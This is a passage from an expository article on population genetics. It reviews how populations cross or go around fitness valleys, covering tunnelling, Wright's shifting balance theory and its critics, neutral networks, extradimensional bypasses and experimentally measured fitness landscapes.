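A population on a slope can improve without crossing a valley, but the easy step up may lead to a lower peak. Weissman and colleagues point out that a pair of mutations that crosses the valley sometimes wins instead. A new mutant with an immediate advantage of 10 percent succeeds about one time in 10, while a neutral mutant that needs a second mutation to gain the same advantage succeeds about one time in 1,000. The number of possible pairs can outweigh this hundredfold disadvantage. A stretch of DNA with 1,000 sites has about 4.5 million double mutants, roughly 1,500 times the number of single mutants. Weissman and colleagues cite a 2007 study of the influenza virus in which pairs of mutations do seem to have driven much of the evolution of a surface protein. The argument depends on what fraction of double mutants are beneficial, and they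 acknowledge that nobody knows this in general.

Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, study a population that can either gain a mutation with an immediate advantage or cross a valley to a type with a larger advantage. Combining the two is strongly harmful, so only one can take over. They call a population greedy if it tends to gain the immediately beneficial mutation even when this leads to a dead end.

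Suppose, as before, that the valley lowers fitness by 1 percent and the final gain is 10 percent. Suppose also that the uphill mutation raises fitness by 5 percent and that all the mutation rates are equal. In a population of 10, drift is so strong that the harmful intermediate fixes almost as easily as the uphill mutation, and Ochs and Desai's formula for small populations puts the chance of crossing the valley at about 29 percent. In a population of 100, selection favours the uphill mutation much more effectively, and the chance drops to about 3 percent. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about 0.2 percent, because the intermediate almost never fixes and tunnelling is still slow.

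Much larger populations again have a fair chance of crossing the valley because the uphill mutation takes time to spread. Type 0 individuals keep producing intermediates during this time, and some of these lead to the fitter type 2, which can still overtake the uphill mutation. In a population of a million with *m* = 0.00001, the uphill mutation takes about 170 generations to reach half the population. Successful type 2 mutants arise about once in 500 generations before the uphill mutation becomes common. (Ochs and Desai use the convention with 2*s*, so this is twice the rate in the earlier example.) Simulations with 1,000 runs for each setting confirmed the overall pattern that populations of intermediate size are the greediest.

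Neither small nor large populations need foresight to cross a valley. Small populations cross because selection is too weak to stop them, and large ones cross because they produce so many mutations that the better combination can arise before the competition between lineages is settled.

### Sex and changing environments

The results above apply to asexual populations, in which a single line of descent must gain both mutations. Sex can bring together mutations from different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, find that recombination can speed up crossing, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, when its rate between the two sites is below about *s*. Well above that rate, recombination breaks up type 2 faster than selection can spread it, so type 2 can spread only once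 both mutations are already fairly common. If the single mutants are substantially less fit, the wait then grows roughly as e^(Nd²/s). For a million individuals, with *d* at 1 percent and *s* at 10 percent, this gives a number with hundreds of digits, compared with a wait of about 1,000 generations without sex.

*Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (Esser and Kraut, 2025) models an asexual population whose conditions alternate, as with the seasons or the dose of a drug. If every intermediate is unfit in every phase, the alternation has little effect. The crossing rate is then an average of the rates in the separate phases, counting only mutants that arise early enough in a favourable phase to survive the next bad one. Crossing becomes much faster if one intermediate is fitter than the starting type during one phase, even though it is less fit on average. The intermediate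 multiplies during this "pit stop" and produces many more of the next mutants before it declines again.

### Wright's shifting balance

Wright's own solution, which he called the shifting balance theory, was drift in small, partly separate groups. In the first of its three phases, drift happens to carry one group down from its peak and across the valley. In the second, selection takes that group up the higher peak. In the third, the group does so well that it grows and sends out more migrants than its neighbours, and these migrants spread the new combination of genes through the rest of the species.

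The theory is appealing for sexual organisms because the exponential delay that recombination causes depends on how many individuals mate with one another. In the example above, the exponent *Nd*²/*s* is 1,000 for a population of a million but 0.1 for a group of 100, so the delay disappears. A small group produces fewer mutations, but Wright hoped to make up for that by having many groups.

In 1997 the geneticists Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli published a critique of the theory. They accepted that drift and selection can move a group from one peak to another under some conditions, but argued that such a shift often needs no drift. Their main theoretical objection was to the third phase. Migrants from the improved group mate with residents, among whom the old gene combination is common. Recombination then splits up the new combination, and its parts are harmful on the old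 background. The gene interactions that made the higher peak hard to reach therefore also hinder the spread of the new combination. It is also hard to bring together the parts of a complex adaptation if each arose through a shift in a different group.

Coyne, Barton and Turelli also found little evidence that the process had mattered. They knew of few observations that the three phases explained better than ordinary selection in a large population, and breeding experiments had not shown that divided populations respond better to selection than undivided ones.

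Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended much of Wright's picture in 1998. They cited field studies showing that in many species local groups often die out and other groups recolonise the sites, so the population structure Wright assumed is common. They also argued that drift, besides pushing groups downhill, can turn differences that depend on gene combinations into differences that selection acts on directly, and can do so differently in different groups. Suppose that mutation A helps only in the presence of B. In a large population where B is rare, A has almost no average benefit, and selection hardly acts on it. If drift makes B common in one group, A becomes reliably useful there and selection can spread it.

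Evidence that species are divided into groups that evolve in different directions makes Wright's conditions more plausible. It does less to answer criticism of the third phase, because it does not show that groups regularly cross valleys and then spread their adaptations to the rest of the species. However, a completed shift leaves few traces of the less fit intermediates, so a lack of clear examples is weaker evidence against the theory than it would be for a process that is easy to observe.

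### When dividing a population helps

In *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, Bitbol and Schwab (2013) examine whether dividing a population can by itself speed up the crossing of a simple valley. Their simplified model consists of asexual groups of equal size that occasionally swap individuals at random. Fitter groups neither grow nor send out more migrants.

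With *D* isolated groups of *N* individuals each, every group is a separate attempt, so the fastest crosses in about 1/*D* of the time an average group needs. If the groups are large enough to cross by tunnelling, this speed-up is cancelled because the tunnelling rate is proportional to population size, and each group therefore takes *D* times as long as the undivided population would. Division helps only if the groups are small enough for sequential fixation, where type 1 can take over much more easily in a smaller population. The undivided population can be in either regime, and the gain is often largest when it is in the tunnelling regime.

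In the worked example, an undivided population of 1,000 needs about a million generations to cross the valley, while ten groups of 100 need about 25,000 if the fastest group determines the crossing time.

This happens only if migration is neither too rare nor too frequent. Type 0 migrants have an advantage in a group that type 1 has taken over, so if they arrive too often, type 0 takes over again before type 2 appears. If migration is too rare, type 2 takes over one group but spreads to the others so slowly that the early crossing helps little. With no migration, the whole population has crossed only when its slowest group has.

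In one set of simulations with seven groups, Bitbol and Schwab found that the divided population crossed 6.54 times as fast as an isolated group, close to the maximum of seven, and 3.47 times as fast as an undivided population of the same total size. The highest suitable migration rate was about 360 times the lowest. But for the ten groups of 100 in the worked example, their formulas give a highest suitable rate less than three times the lowest, so the actual gain would probably be well below the maximum. Dividing a population into more, smaller groups raises the possible gain but narrows the range of suitable migration rates, because type 2 has more groups to spread through.

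These results support part of Wright's argument, since neither local extinction nor extra migration from successful groups is necessary. But they do not answer Coyne, Barton and Turelli's objection to the third phase. In an asexual population, a type 2 migrant passes on both mutations together in any group it enters, because there is no recombination to separate them.

Bitbol and Schwab also apply their theory to *E. coli*, which has a very low mutation rate of about 9 in 100 billion per site per cell division. They consider 100 groups of 50,000 bacteria, about the number of wells in a standard laboratory plate, and a final fitness gain of 1 percent. The groups are small enough for sequential fixation only if the intermediate reduces fitness by no more than about 0.02 percent. Within that range, subdividing the population can speed up crossing by a factor of up to about 270. But even with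 a neutral intermediate, the subdivided population needs about 130 million divisions and the undivided one 2.4 billion. An experimenter could not expect to see a particular valley crossed, although a real landscape may have so many valleys that a population crosses one fairly often.

Experiments on divided populations have given mixed results, as Bitbol and Schwab noted. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues reported in 2012 that subdivision slowed adaptation in yeast. Beneficial mutations took longer to spread between groups, and the wider search did not make up for the delay. In 2015 Nahum and colleagues reported that *E. coli* populations with restricted migration improved more slowly at first but ended up fitter than well-mixed ones, as expected on a landscape with several peaks.

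Neither result is a direct test of valley crossing. In yeast, beneficial mutations may have been so plentiful that searching elsewhere offered little advantage. In the bacteria, dividing the population could have helped without any group losing fitness. Different groups can climb different peaks from the same starting point, and the group on the highest peak can then take over the rest. Bitbol and Schwab mention a related benefit, which their model leaves out: isolation protects some groups from the first beneficial mutation to spread, giving them time to find a better route. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to reconstruct the intermediate genotypes in the winning line and measure whether any was less fit than its parent.

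## Going round a valley: neutral paths and added dimensions

Drift and tunnelling take a population through a valley, but Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and another founder of population genetics, doubted that populations often need to go through one. In a 1931 letter to Wright, he pointed out that a peak must be a maximum in every direction. On a curve, about half of the points with zero slope are maxima. On a surface, a point with zero slope must be a maximum in two directions to be a peak, and Fisher guessed that only about a quarter are. With *n* genes, the share would be roughly 1 in 2^*n*, and each new mutation would have an even chance of opening a way up from what had been a peak.

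*Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) relates Wright and Fisher's disagreements to their different aims. Fisher wanted a law about natural selection alone, while Wright wanted to follow all changes in gene frequencies, including those that might move a population off its peak. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (Østman and Adami, 2013) summarises Fisher's second answer to Wright, which was that landscapes change often enough that a population can stay on its peak until some mutation becomes useful.

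### Peaks become rarer and more numerous

Fisher's estimate treats each direction as a separate coin toss. If that were right for genotypes with *L* two-letter sites, each of the 2^*L* genotypes would have a 1 in 2^*L* chance of being a peak, and a landscape would have one peak on average.

In the House of Cards model, where fitness is random, the chance that a genotype is fitter than all its neighbours is 1/(*L* + 1). This is far higher than if each comparison were a separate coin toss, because the same genotype takes part in all of them. With 20 sites, a genotype of median fitness has about one chance in a million of beating all its neighbours, but one fitter than 99 percent of genotypes has an 82 percent chance.

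| Two-letter sites | Genotypes | Share that are peaks | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 93 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 21 | about 50,000 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 in 101 | about 10^28 |

Each extra site doubles the number of genotypes but only slightly lowers the share that are peaks, so the number of peaks grows even as their share falls. Fisher's view that peaks are rare and Wright's view that there are many of them are therefore both right. In 1932 Wright guessed that there might be 10^800 peaks among 10^1000 gene combinations, or one in every 10^200.

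Neither figure is the chance of getting stuck. An adaptive walk always ends on a peak, and on a House of Cards landscape it gets there quickly. Each uphill step roughly halves the share of genotypes that are fitter. With 1,000 sites, about ten halvings bring that share below 1 in 1,000, so the population then has less than one fitter neighbour on average. Many dimensions alone are therefore not enough to keep a population moving. The landscape also needs a helpful structure, such as many neighbouring genotypes that are equally fit.

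### Networks of working molecules

In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970), the British biologist John Maynard Smith asked what proteins must be like if evolution hardly ever crosses a valley. He compared protein evolution to a game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every intermediate must be a word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Some words, like some useful proteins, may not be connected to the rest in this way.

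Let *N* be the number of proteins that a single mutation can make from a working protein, and *f* the fraction of these that are at least as good in some environment. If *fN* is greater than 1, each working protein leads on average to more than one other, and the working proteins form an extended network. If *fN* is less than 1, most chains of such mutations soon end. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid, since each position has 19 alternatives, but the genetic code allows a single mutation to reach only about 1,000 of them. So *f* has to exceed about 1 in 1,000 for an extended network to form. The share of working proteins among all possible sequences can be much lower, because a neighbour of a working protein is more likely to work than a random sequence is.

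An editor's note to an earlier version of the argument, Maynard Smith's *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), gives a formula for the share *p* of working proteins that lie outside the main network:

p = e^((p − 1)fN)

About 20 percent of working proteins are unreachable when *fN* is 2, and fewer than 1 percent are when it is 5. Maynard Smith had no measurement of *f*, and his main reason for thinking that *fN* exceeds 1 was that proteins have evolved. By 1970 he could also cite evidence that many amino-acid substitutions make little difference to a protein's function.

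RNA allows a more direct check, because a computer can predict how a short RNA molecule folds. The pattern of paired letters in the folded molecule serves as its phenotype. Sequences that share a fold and are linked by single mutations form a neutral network. Manrubia and Cuesta (2010), in *Neutral networks of genotypes*, estimate that about 10^28 sequences are compatible with the fold of a 76-letter transfer RNA. Among 35-letter sequences, around 1,000 common folds are each about a thousand times as frequent as the millions of rare ones. The networks of the common folds extend across the whole space of sequences, and changing at most about a fifth of a sequence's letters is enough to get from one common fold to another.

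A population that drifts along a neutral network gains no fitness, but the genotypes one mutation away from it change, and one of them may have a better phenotype. Manrubia and Cuesta describe an experiment from 2000 in which Erik Schultes and David Bartel started from two RNA enzymes with different functions. The enzymes' sequences were no more alike than expected by chance. After about 40 changes, Schultes and Bartel found two sequences that differed at only two sites and still performed the two original functions without much loss.

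Larger systems seem to have such networks too. Wagner's *High-Dimensional Adaptive Landscapes Facilitate Evolutionary Innovation* describes simulations of metabolism in which a genotype is a list of the chemical reactions an organism can carry out, chosen from about 5,000. The simulations added or removed one reaction at a time, kept only changes that let the organism live on the same foods, and reached metabolisms that shared fewer than a quarter of their reactions.

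### Holey landscapes and the objection to them

Percolation theory, which studies when randomly placed points join into large clusters, uses the same reasoning as Maynard Smith's condition. Suppose each genotype has *D* neighbours and a fraction *p* of all genotypes, scattered at random, are fit. A path reaching a fit genotype has *D* − 1 ways to continue, so a cluster spanning the space appears when (*D* − 1)*p* exceeds 1. For a stretch of DNA with 1,000 sites, roughly one fit genotype in 3,000 is enough.

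In the 1990s, Sergey Gavrilets used this argument to propose "holey" landscapes, in which ridges of nearly equal fitness run through the whole space and unfit genotypes are holes that a population can go around. On such a landscape, Wright's problem largely disappears.

Østman and Adami object that peaks do not disappear as dimensions are added. They counted peaks in NK landscapes, where each site's contribution to fitness depends on *K* other sites. Landscapes with 20 sites had an average of 98 peaks when *K* was 2 and 720 when *K* was 4. With *K* fixed at 8, the number of peaks grew exponentially as they went from 21 sites to 30. They also found that high peaks tend to lie close to one another, so the valleys between them are often narrow.

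But this count can't show whether neutral ridges exist in nature. The fitness contributions in these NK landscapes are random decimals, so two neighbours practically never have the same fitness, and exactly neutral ridges don't form however many sites there are. Gavrilets's argument depends on the opposite simplification, treating genotypes of similar fitness as equal.

Both descriptions can be true of one landscape. In a House of Cards landscape with 1,000 four-letter sites and fitness spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1 genotype in 3,000 is a strict peak. Each genotype with fitness above 0.999 has about three neighbours that are also above 0.999, and by the formula in Maynard Smith's paper, about 94 percent of these genotypes belong to one connected network. No step within the network lowers fitness by more than 0.001. In a population of 100, drift outweighs such small differences, so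 the network is in effect a neutral ridge. In a population of a million, selection acts on most of these differences, and the same network is full of small peaks and valleys.

The dispute is also about how long each route takes. In a simulation by Østman and Adami, a population of 100 could reach a target through two mutations, the first lowering fitness from 1 to 0.7, or along a longer ridge of neutral mutations. Unless mutations were rare, it usually went through the valley. This is a good reason not to assume that populations take a ridge whenever one exists. However, the simulation had one short valley and one long ridge, and the outcome in a real landscape also depends on how many of each are nearby.

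### Bypasses through added dimensions

A route round a valley can also go uphill. The biologist Michael Conrad argued in 1990 that adding a dimension to a landscape can turn a peak into a saddle, with an uphill path leading away from it. Such a path is called an extradimensional bypass. The earlier three-site example contains one, since temporarily gaining the mutation *C* opens an uphill route from *ab* to *AB*.

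Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, looked for paths around fitness valleys in GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds antibodies. They chose four sites known for strong interactions and made nearly all of the 20^4 = 160,000 possible variants. They measured fitness by how well each variant folded and bound an antibody fragment in the test tube, and used a statistical model to estimate the fitness of the missing 6.6 percent.

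With only two amino acids allowed at each site, as in most earlier studies, the landscape looked restrictive. In 29 such sub-landscapes where the quadruple mutant was the only peak, fitness rose at every step on between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct routes to it. The researchers then sampled about 20,000 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis and searched for ways round them. In more than 40 percent of cases, they found a route that used a third amino acid, *x*, at one of the two sites. For example, the protein could go from *ab* to *xb*, then *xB*, then *AB*, with fitness rising at each step. A temporary mutation at another site worked in fewer than 20 percent of cases, but the experiment included only two other sites, while the full protein has 54, each with 19 alternative amino acids.

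The complete landscape had 30 peaks. A random landscape of this size would have about 2,080, so GB1 is much smoother, even at sites chosen for their interactions. Fifteen of the peaks were fitter than the natural protein. Direct uphill routes gave 34 percent of genotypes access to all fifteen, and allowing indirect routes raised this to 93 percent. These percentages measure which routes exist, and a population with access to all fifteen peaks may still end up on the lowest of them. But few simulated populations got stuck on very poor peaks. When each step was the largest available improvement, 99 percent of starting genotypes led to one of the fifteen. A measured landscape of the bacterial enzyme DHFR also has both many peaks and wide access.

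Extra dimensions do not always help, but they seemed to in one experiment on walking. In *Making Evolution an Offer It Can't Refuse*, Bongard and Paul (2001) evolved a simulated two-legged robot controlled by a neural network with 60 weights. They evolved only the weights in 30 runs, and in another 30 they also evolved the widths of the lower legs, upper legs and waist. The runs with 63 parameters tended to produce better walkers, although they had a larger space to search. The final bodies did not converge on any one design, so Bongard and Paul attribute the improvement to paths around fitness valleys through the added dimensions, rather than to a better body.

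Their evidence for this is indirect. In one lineage they examined, eight mutations, one of which thickened the lower legs, raised the distance walked from 15.03 to 23.17. Without that mutation the distance was still 20.87, so the changes to the controller improved walking on their own and did not need a way round a valley. A second robot carried blocks of extra mass, with eight further parameters setting their size and position. Only 2 of 20 runs produced stable walking, whether or not the blocks could evolve. An added dimension helps only if it contains a useful route, and it always enlarges the space that has to be searched. The same caution applies to the idea that extra parameters give neural networks a way round barriers.

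### Why the map from genotype to phenotype matters

Neutral networks and bypasses work together when many genotypes produce the same phenotype. Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) tested this in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* by giving random fitness values to phenotypes instead of genotypes. All sequences with the same fold then have the same fitness, but a slightly different fold may be much better or much worse. They picked random pairs of starting and target phenotypes, gave the target the highest fitness, and checked whether a path connected the two without fitness ever falling.

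| Model | Chance that a path exists |
|---|---|
| RNA folds, 12 and 15 letters | 97% and 98% |
| Protein complexes built from tiles, two versions | 91% and 92% |
| Proteins folded into a full 5 × 5 square | 99.5% |
| Proteins folded into a full 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 67% |
| Proteins folded freely on a flat grid, 20 and 25 units | 0.4% and 1.3% |

To find out what made the difference, Greenbury and colleagues swapped the phenotypes of randomly chosen genotypes. This broke up the neutral networks but left every phenotype as common as before. The chance fell from 97 to 38 percent for the shorter RNA and from 67 percent to zero for the cube. It also fell steeply when only some of the sites could mutate, so both neutral networks and high dimension contribute.

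The freely folding proteins have almost no neutral networks. Nearly 98 percent of their sequences have no single best fold, and each fold has only five to eight sequences, compared with about 40,000 in the shorter RNA.

*Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* (Srivastava, Louis and Martin, 2026) explains the pattern with a version of the House of Cards formula. If fitness is random and a neutral network has ε different phenotypes within one mutation of it, the probability that the whole network is a peak is 1/(ε + 1). A single RNA sequence of 12 letters has only 36 neighbours, many with the same fold or none, but a large network can border on far more phenotypes than any one member does.

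Greenbury and colleagues conclude that true fitness valleys are probably rare. This is plausible for molecules whose fitness depends only on their shape. Many proteins also need particular amino acids at their binding sites, and Greenbury and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves fewer neutral changes and fewer ways round a valley.

Their simulations of evolving populations are also less encouraging than their searches for paths. For natural RNA folds of 20 to 40 letters, at least 98.7 percent of the searches that finished found a path, although about half of all searches at 40 letters ran out of computing time. When fitness was random, genetically varied populations reached the target by such a path about 30 percent of the time at 20 letters and almost never at 40. When fitness rose with similarity to the target fold, they succeeded in every run that finished.

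The rules for which RNA letters pair also affect how often populations reach the highest fitness. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules can determine the success of adaptive RNA evolution* (2026) compares ten sets of these rules, using 1,000 simulated adaptive walks on each of 200 random landscapes per set. With the best three sets, which included the natural rules, more than 80 percent of populations on average reached the highest fitness.

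### Closed routes and entropic traps

Some bypasses require amino acid changes that a single DNA mutation cannot produce. An amino acid has 19 alternatives, but changing one letter of DNA can produce only about six of them. For the four sites in GB1, this reduces the number of neighbours from 76 to about 24. Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis with this restriction and found that fewer beneficial variants were reachable, although indirect routes still made many more reachable than direct routes alone.

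Extra routes can also lead to lower peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report that in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, allowing more letters at each site increases the number of uphill paths to the highest peak but decreases their share of all uphill paths. Something similar can happen on neutral networks when a less fit phenotype is more common. In a simulation of 12-letter RNA, a population could reach two phenotypes fitter than its current one. The more common of the two could take over even though the rarer one was fitter, because mutation produced the common one much sooner.

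A neutral network can also hold a population for a very long time simply because it is so large. Selection doesn't guide the population across the network, so it may wander without finding the few places where a better phenotype is one mutation away. Biologists call this an entropic trap. Neutral mutations become fixed in a population only at the rate they arise in a single individual. If a gene has 100 sites, each mutating once in 100 million generations, and half the mutations are neutral, one neutral change fixes about every 2 million generations. Forty changes, as many as separated the two RNA enzymes from their meeting point, would take 80 million generations even if every change led toward that point. A virus that mutates a thousand times as fast would need 80,000 generations.

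Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations of Biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of numerical genes. Each mutation changes one gene by one unit, so each genotype has few neighbours. When similar figures had similar fitness, uphill or level paths to the target figure usually existed, but very few populations reached it. On average, 68 percent of adaptive walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32 percent were still moving after a million steps. Theory suggests that entropic traps are easier to escape than peaks, because a population on a neutral network can leave without losing fitness if it has enough time.

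## Measured fitness landscapes: rugged, but how hard to climb?

Wright and Fisher could not measure the landscapes they argued about. Experimenters can now make every combination of letters at a few chosen sites, measure the fitness of each, and simulate uphill walks on the resulting landscape. They have found many peaks, as Wright expected, but the share of walks that end on high peaks varies widely between landscapes.

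### Nine letters in a resistance gene

*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest measured landscapes. It covers part of the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers edited nine neighbouring DNA letters in the bacterium's own copy of the gene. These letters encode three amino acids in the enzyme's active site, where changes often make the bacterium resistant. Nine letters give 4^9 = 262,144 variants. The researchers grew all of them together with trimethoprim in six parallel cultures and sequenced the gene before and after 14 hours. They calculated fitness for 99.7 percent of the variants from the change in each one's frequency.

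About 93 percent of the variants did as badly as those with no working enzyme. Papkou and colleagues dropped the failed variants that had only failed neighbours. The largest connected network among the rest contained 135,178 variants and 514 peaks. Most of these peaks (408) were less fit than the natural gene, but 74 (14 percent) were much fitter and made the bacteria at least 100 times as resistant.

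Of a million simulated adaptive walks from random starting variants, 76.5 percent ended on one of the 74 high peaks, after 5.6 mutations on average. In simulations of whole populations, where several mutants could compete at once, the figure was 73.1 percent.

The high peaks are easy to find because the uphill routes to them start from mostly the same variants. Almost every working variant has aspartate or glutamate, two similar amino acids, at the middle position. A single DNA mutation can turn one into the other, and a population that acquires either can usually go on to reach many different high peaks. Half of the high peaks can be reached uphill from at least 69 percent of all variants, whereas half of the low peaks can be reached from no more than 28 variants. Detours matter much less than in GB1. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averages 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if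 the landscape were smooth.

A thousand walks from the same variant typically ended on about 30 different high peaks, so which one a population reaches depends largely on chance. Whether it reaches any depends mostly on where it starts, since for 21 percent of starting variants, none of the thousand walks reached a high peak.

### Is DHFR typical?

Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same result, 76.4 percent. They then restored the failed variants that the original analysis had dropped. The number of peaks rose from 514 to 4,055, and 69.1 percent of walks reached the highest 14 percent of these. Nearly all the added peaks must be variants whose enzyme hardly works, where small differences in measured fitness could easily be noise. The landscape's ruggedness therefore depends heavily on which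 genotypes are counted, but the chance of reaching a high peak changes much less.

Li and Zhang applied the same test to five other published landscapes. The last column of the table compares each landscape's number of peaks with the average number after they randomly shuffled the fitness values among the genotypes.

| Landscape and what the experiment measured | Variable sites | Peaks | Peaks relative to shuffled landscape |
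|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR, growth with trimethoprim | 9, four letters each | 4,055 | 43% |
| Start signal for protein production in *E. coli*, protein output | 9, four letters each | 2,388 | 27% |
| Yeast transfer RNA, fitness | 10, two or three letters each | 85 | 27% |
| Omicron spike protein, binding to human receptor | 15, two letters each | 135 | 7% |
| Sea anemone fluorescent protein, brightness | 13, two amino acids each | 75 | 13% |
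| GB1, binding to antibody | 4, twenty amino acids each | 182 | 9% |

The share of walks that reached the highest 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 percent, for the fluorescent protein, to 96.9 percent. Even on random House of Cards landscapes, about a quarter of walks reach the top 14 percent of peaks, because walking uphill favours high peaks. A quarter is therefore a better baseline than 14 percent, and by that standard the fluorescent protein's landscape is only slightly easier to climb than a random one.

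Li and Zhang also compared each landscape with Rough Mount Fuji landscapes (a smooth slope plus random variation) of the same size and with a similar share of peaks. The real landscapes were about as easy to climb as these, or harder, so the DHFR result seems less surprising than it did at first. Papkou and colleagues had thought their landscape had about as many peaks as a random one, but Li and Zhang found an error in that calculation. The 514 peaks are about 35 percent of the number expected if fitness is shuffled among only the working variants, and 9 percent if it is shuffled among all variants in the network.

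Papkou and colleagues had suggested that walks succeed because higher peaks have larger basins, where a peak's basin is all the genotypes with an uphill route to it. Li and Zhang found this relationship in all six landscapes. But it was strongest in the fluorescent protein, where the fewest walks succeeded, so it cannot be enough by itself to make walks succeed. In their Rough Mount Fuji simulations, the share of genotypes that were peaks predicted success far better than this relationship did, and having fewer peaks made the high ones easier to reach.

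### A binding site and an antibody

TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes off by attaching to a short stretch of DNA, is a harder case. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) varied eight letters of this binding site and measured how strongly each version shut down a gene for a fluorescent protein. They found 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants. Only 58 of these peaks, or 3 percent, shut the gene down more strongly than the natural site, and about 20 percent of adaptive walks ended on one of them.

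"Navigable" seems a generous word for a landscape on which four in five walks end below the natural site. But 20 percent of walks reach a high peak, which is nearly seven times high peaks' share of all peaks. The 20 percent figure is also not directly comparable with the 76.5 percent for DHFR, because this study defines a high peak more strictly.

The count of peaks is also uncertain. After quality checks, Westmann and colleagues had data for only 27 percent of the possible sequences, so a typical variant had about 8 measured neighbours out of 24. A variant whose fitter neighbours are all missing looks like a peak. Shuffling the measurements gave about 2,720 peaks, or 15 percent of variants, whereas a complete random landscape would have 4 percent. The treatment of missing data can also change the count greatly. For GB1, Li and Zhang left out the unmeasured variants and counted 182 peaks,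 while Wu and colleagues filled in estimates and counted 30.

Where interactions occur can matter more than how many peaks they create. Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, made all 1,024 combinations of changes at ten sites in an antibody against the COVID-19 virus and selected for stable folding. One mutation, at site 53, altered the effects of changes at nearly all the other sites, so they call the site an epistatic hotspot.

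Schulz and colleagues divided the landscape into variants with and without the mutation at site 53. The half with it had more peaks, yet its fittest variant was easier to reach. Nearly all starting points had an uphill route to that variant, and about half of them led there more often than not. In the half without the mutation, very few starting points gave access to the top. A mutation at site 50 reduced ruggedness but closed off routes. Because the mutation at site 53 is also very beneficial by itself, populations usually acquire it first, and it then steers them toward the top.

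The middle amino acid of the DHFR segment may have a similar role. Among simulated walks that reached high peaks, 78 percent began by gaining aspartate or glutamate at that position. *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape* (Baheti, Raj and Saini, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that mutations in two of the three DNA letters encoding this amino acid were the most likely to change how other mutations interact. But the journal's editors judged the evidence inadequate, partly because the analysis did not account for measurement noise.

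### Why counting peaks is not enough

Within one family of model landscapes, more peaks usually mean less chance of reaching a high one. Peak counts are a much less reliable guide when comparing different kinds of landscape. Even in Li and Zhang's data, the full DHFR landscape has a larger share of peaks than the fluorescent protein's landscape, but more than twice as many of its walks succeed.

House of Cards landscapes have a great many peaks, and yet those peaks have huge basins. Pahujani and Krug begin with direct routes between two genotypes that differ at *l* sites. If a fraction β of all genotypes have fitness between those of the two ends, the *l* − 1 intermediates on a given route all fall in this range with probability β^(l−1). They are also in rising order with probability 1/(*l* − 1)!. Since there are *l*! direct routes, the expected number that go uphill throughout is

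l! × β^(l−1) / (l − 1)! = lβ^(l−1)

With 20 differences and β at 0.9, there are 2.7 direct uphill routes on average. With 100 differences the average falls to 0.003, so distant genotypes have a direct uphill route only if one is very near the bottom of the fitness range and the other very near the top. Each indirect route is less likely to go uphill all the way, but there are so many of them that they greatly increase access. Srivastava and colleagues report that with four letters per site and many sites, the basin of an average peak contains about 53 percent of all genotypes.

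A typical genotype therefore has uphill routes to about half of all the peaks. But a walk can end on only one of them, and most are not especially high. This is why basins can be large even though walks on random landscapes have a modest success rate.

Sparse NK landscapes, where each site interacts with only a few others, have the opposite problem. Suppose a genotype has 100 two-letter sites in 50 separate pairs, and each pair adds its own random contribution to fitness. On average, one pair in three has reciprocal sign epistasis. The expected number of peaks is (4/3)^50, or about 1.8 million, compared with roughly 10^28 on a House of Cards landscape of the same size.

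However, a reciprocal pair that starts on the lower of its two peaks can never reach the higher one. No change elsewhere can open a detour, because no other site affects the pair. The probability that a given pair is reciprocal and starts on its lower peak is 1/12, so only (11/12)^50, or about 1.3 percent, of genotypes have any uphill route to the highest peak. With 1,000 sites, the share is less than one in 10^18. A valley that is the same on every genetic background blocks all long routes that have to cross it, even if the landscape has few peaks.

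In Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, by contrast, fitness tends to rise toward a reference genotype. Even if this overall slope is slight, the reference genotype is accessible with high probability when there are many sites, despite the local peaks.

### Measuring where populations end up

Evolution may not need an uphill route to the highest peak to reach high fitness. On the landscape of 50 pairs, a random adaptive walk ends with about five in six pairs in their best combination and the rest in their second best. It almost never reaches the highest peak, but it usually gets fairly close to the maximum fitness.

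Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account, which they call navigational ruggedness:

R_N = 1 − Σ P_reach(peak) × f_rel(peak)

The sum runs over all peaks. P_reach is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, and f_rel is that peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the highest one. R_N is therefore the average shortfall in fitness at the end of a walk. If 80 percent of walks end on a peak of fitness 1 and the other 20 percent end on nine peaks of fitness 0.2, R_N is 1 − (0.8 + 0.04) = 0.16. Counting all ten peaks equally would give an average shortfall of 0.72 and make the landscape look far harder to climb than it is.

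Srivastava and colleagues tested the measure on model landscapes with four sites. For most types, neither the number of peaks nor the size of the highest peak's basin correlated strongly with R_N. The unweighted average height of the peaks made Rough Mount Fuji landscapes look too difficult. It made another landscape look too easy, because they had designed its low peaks to have large basins.

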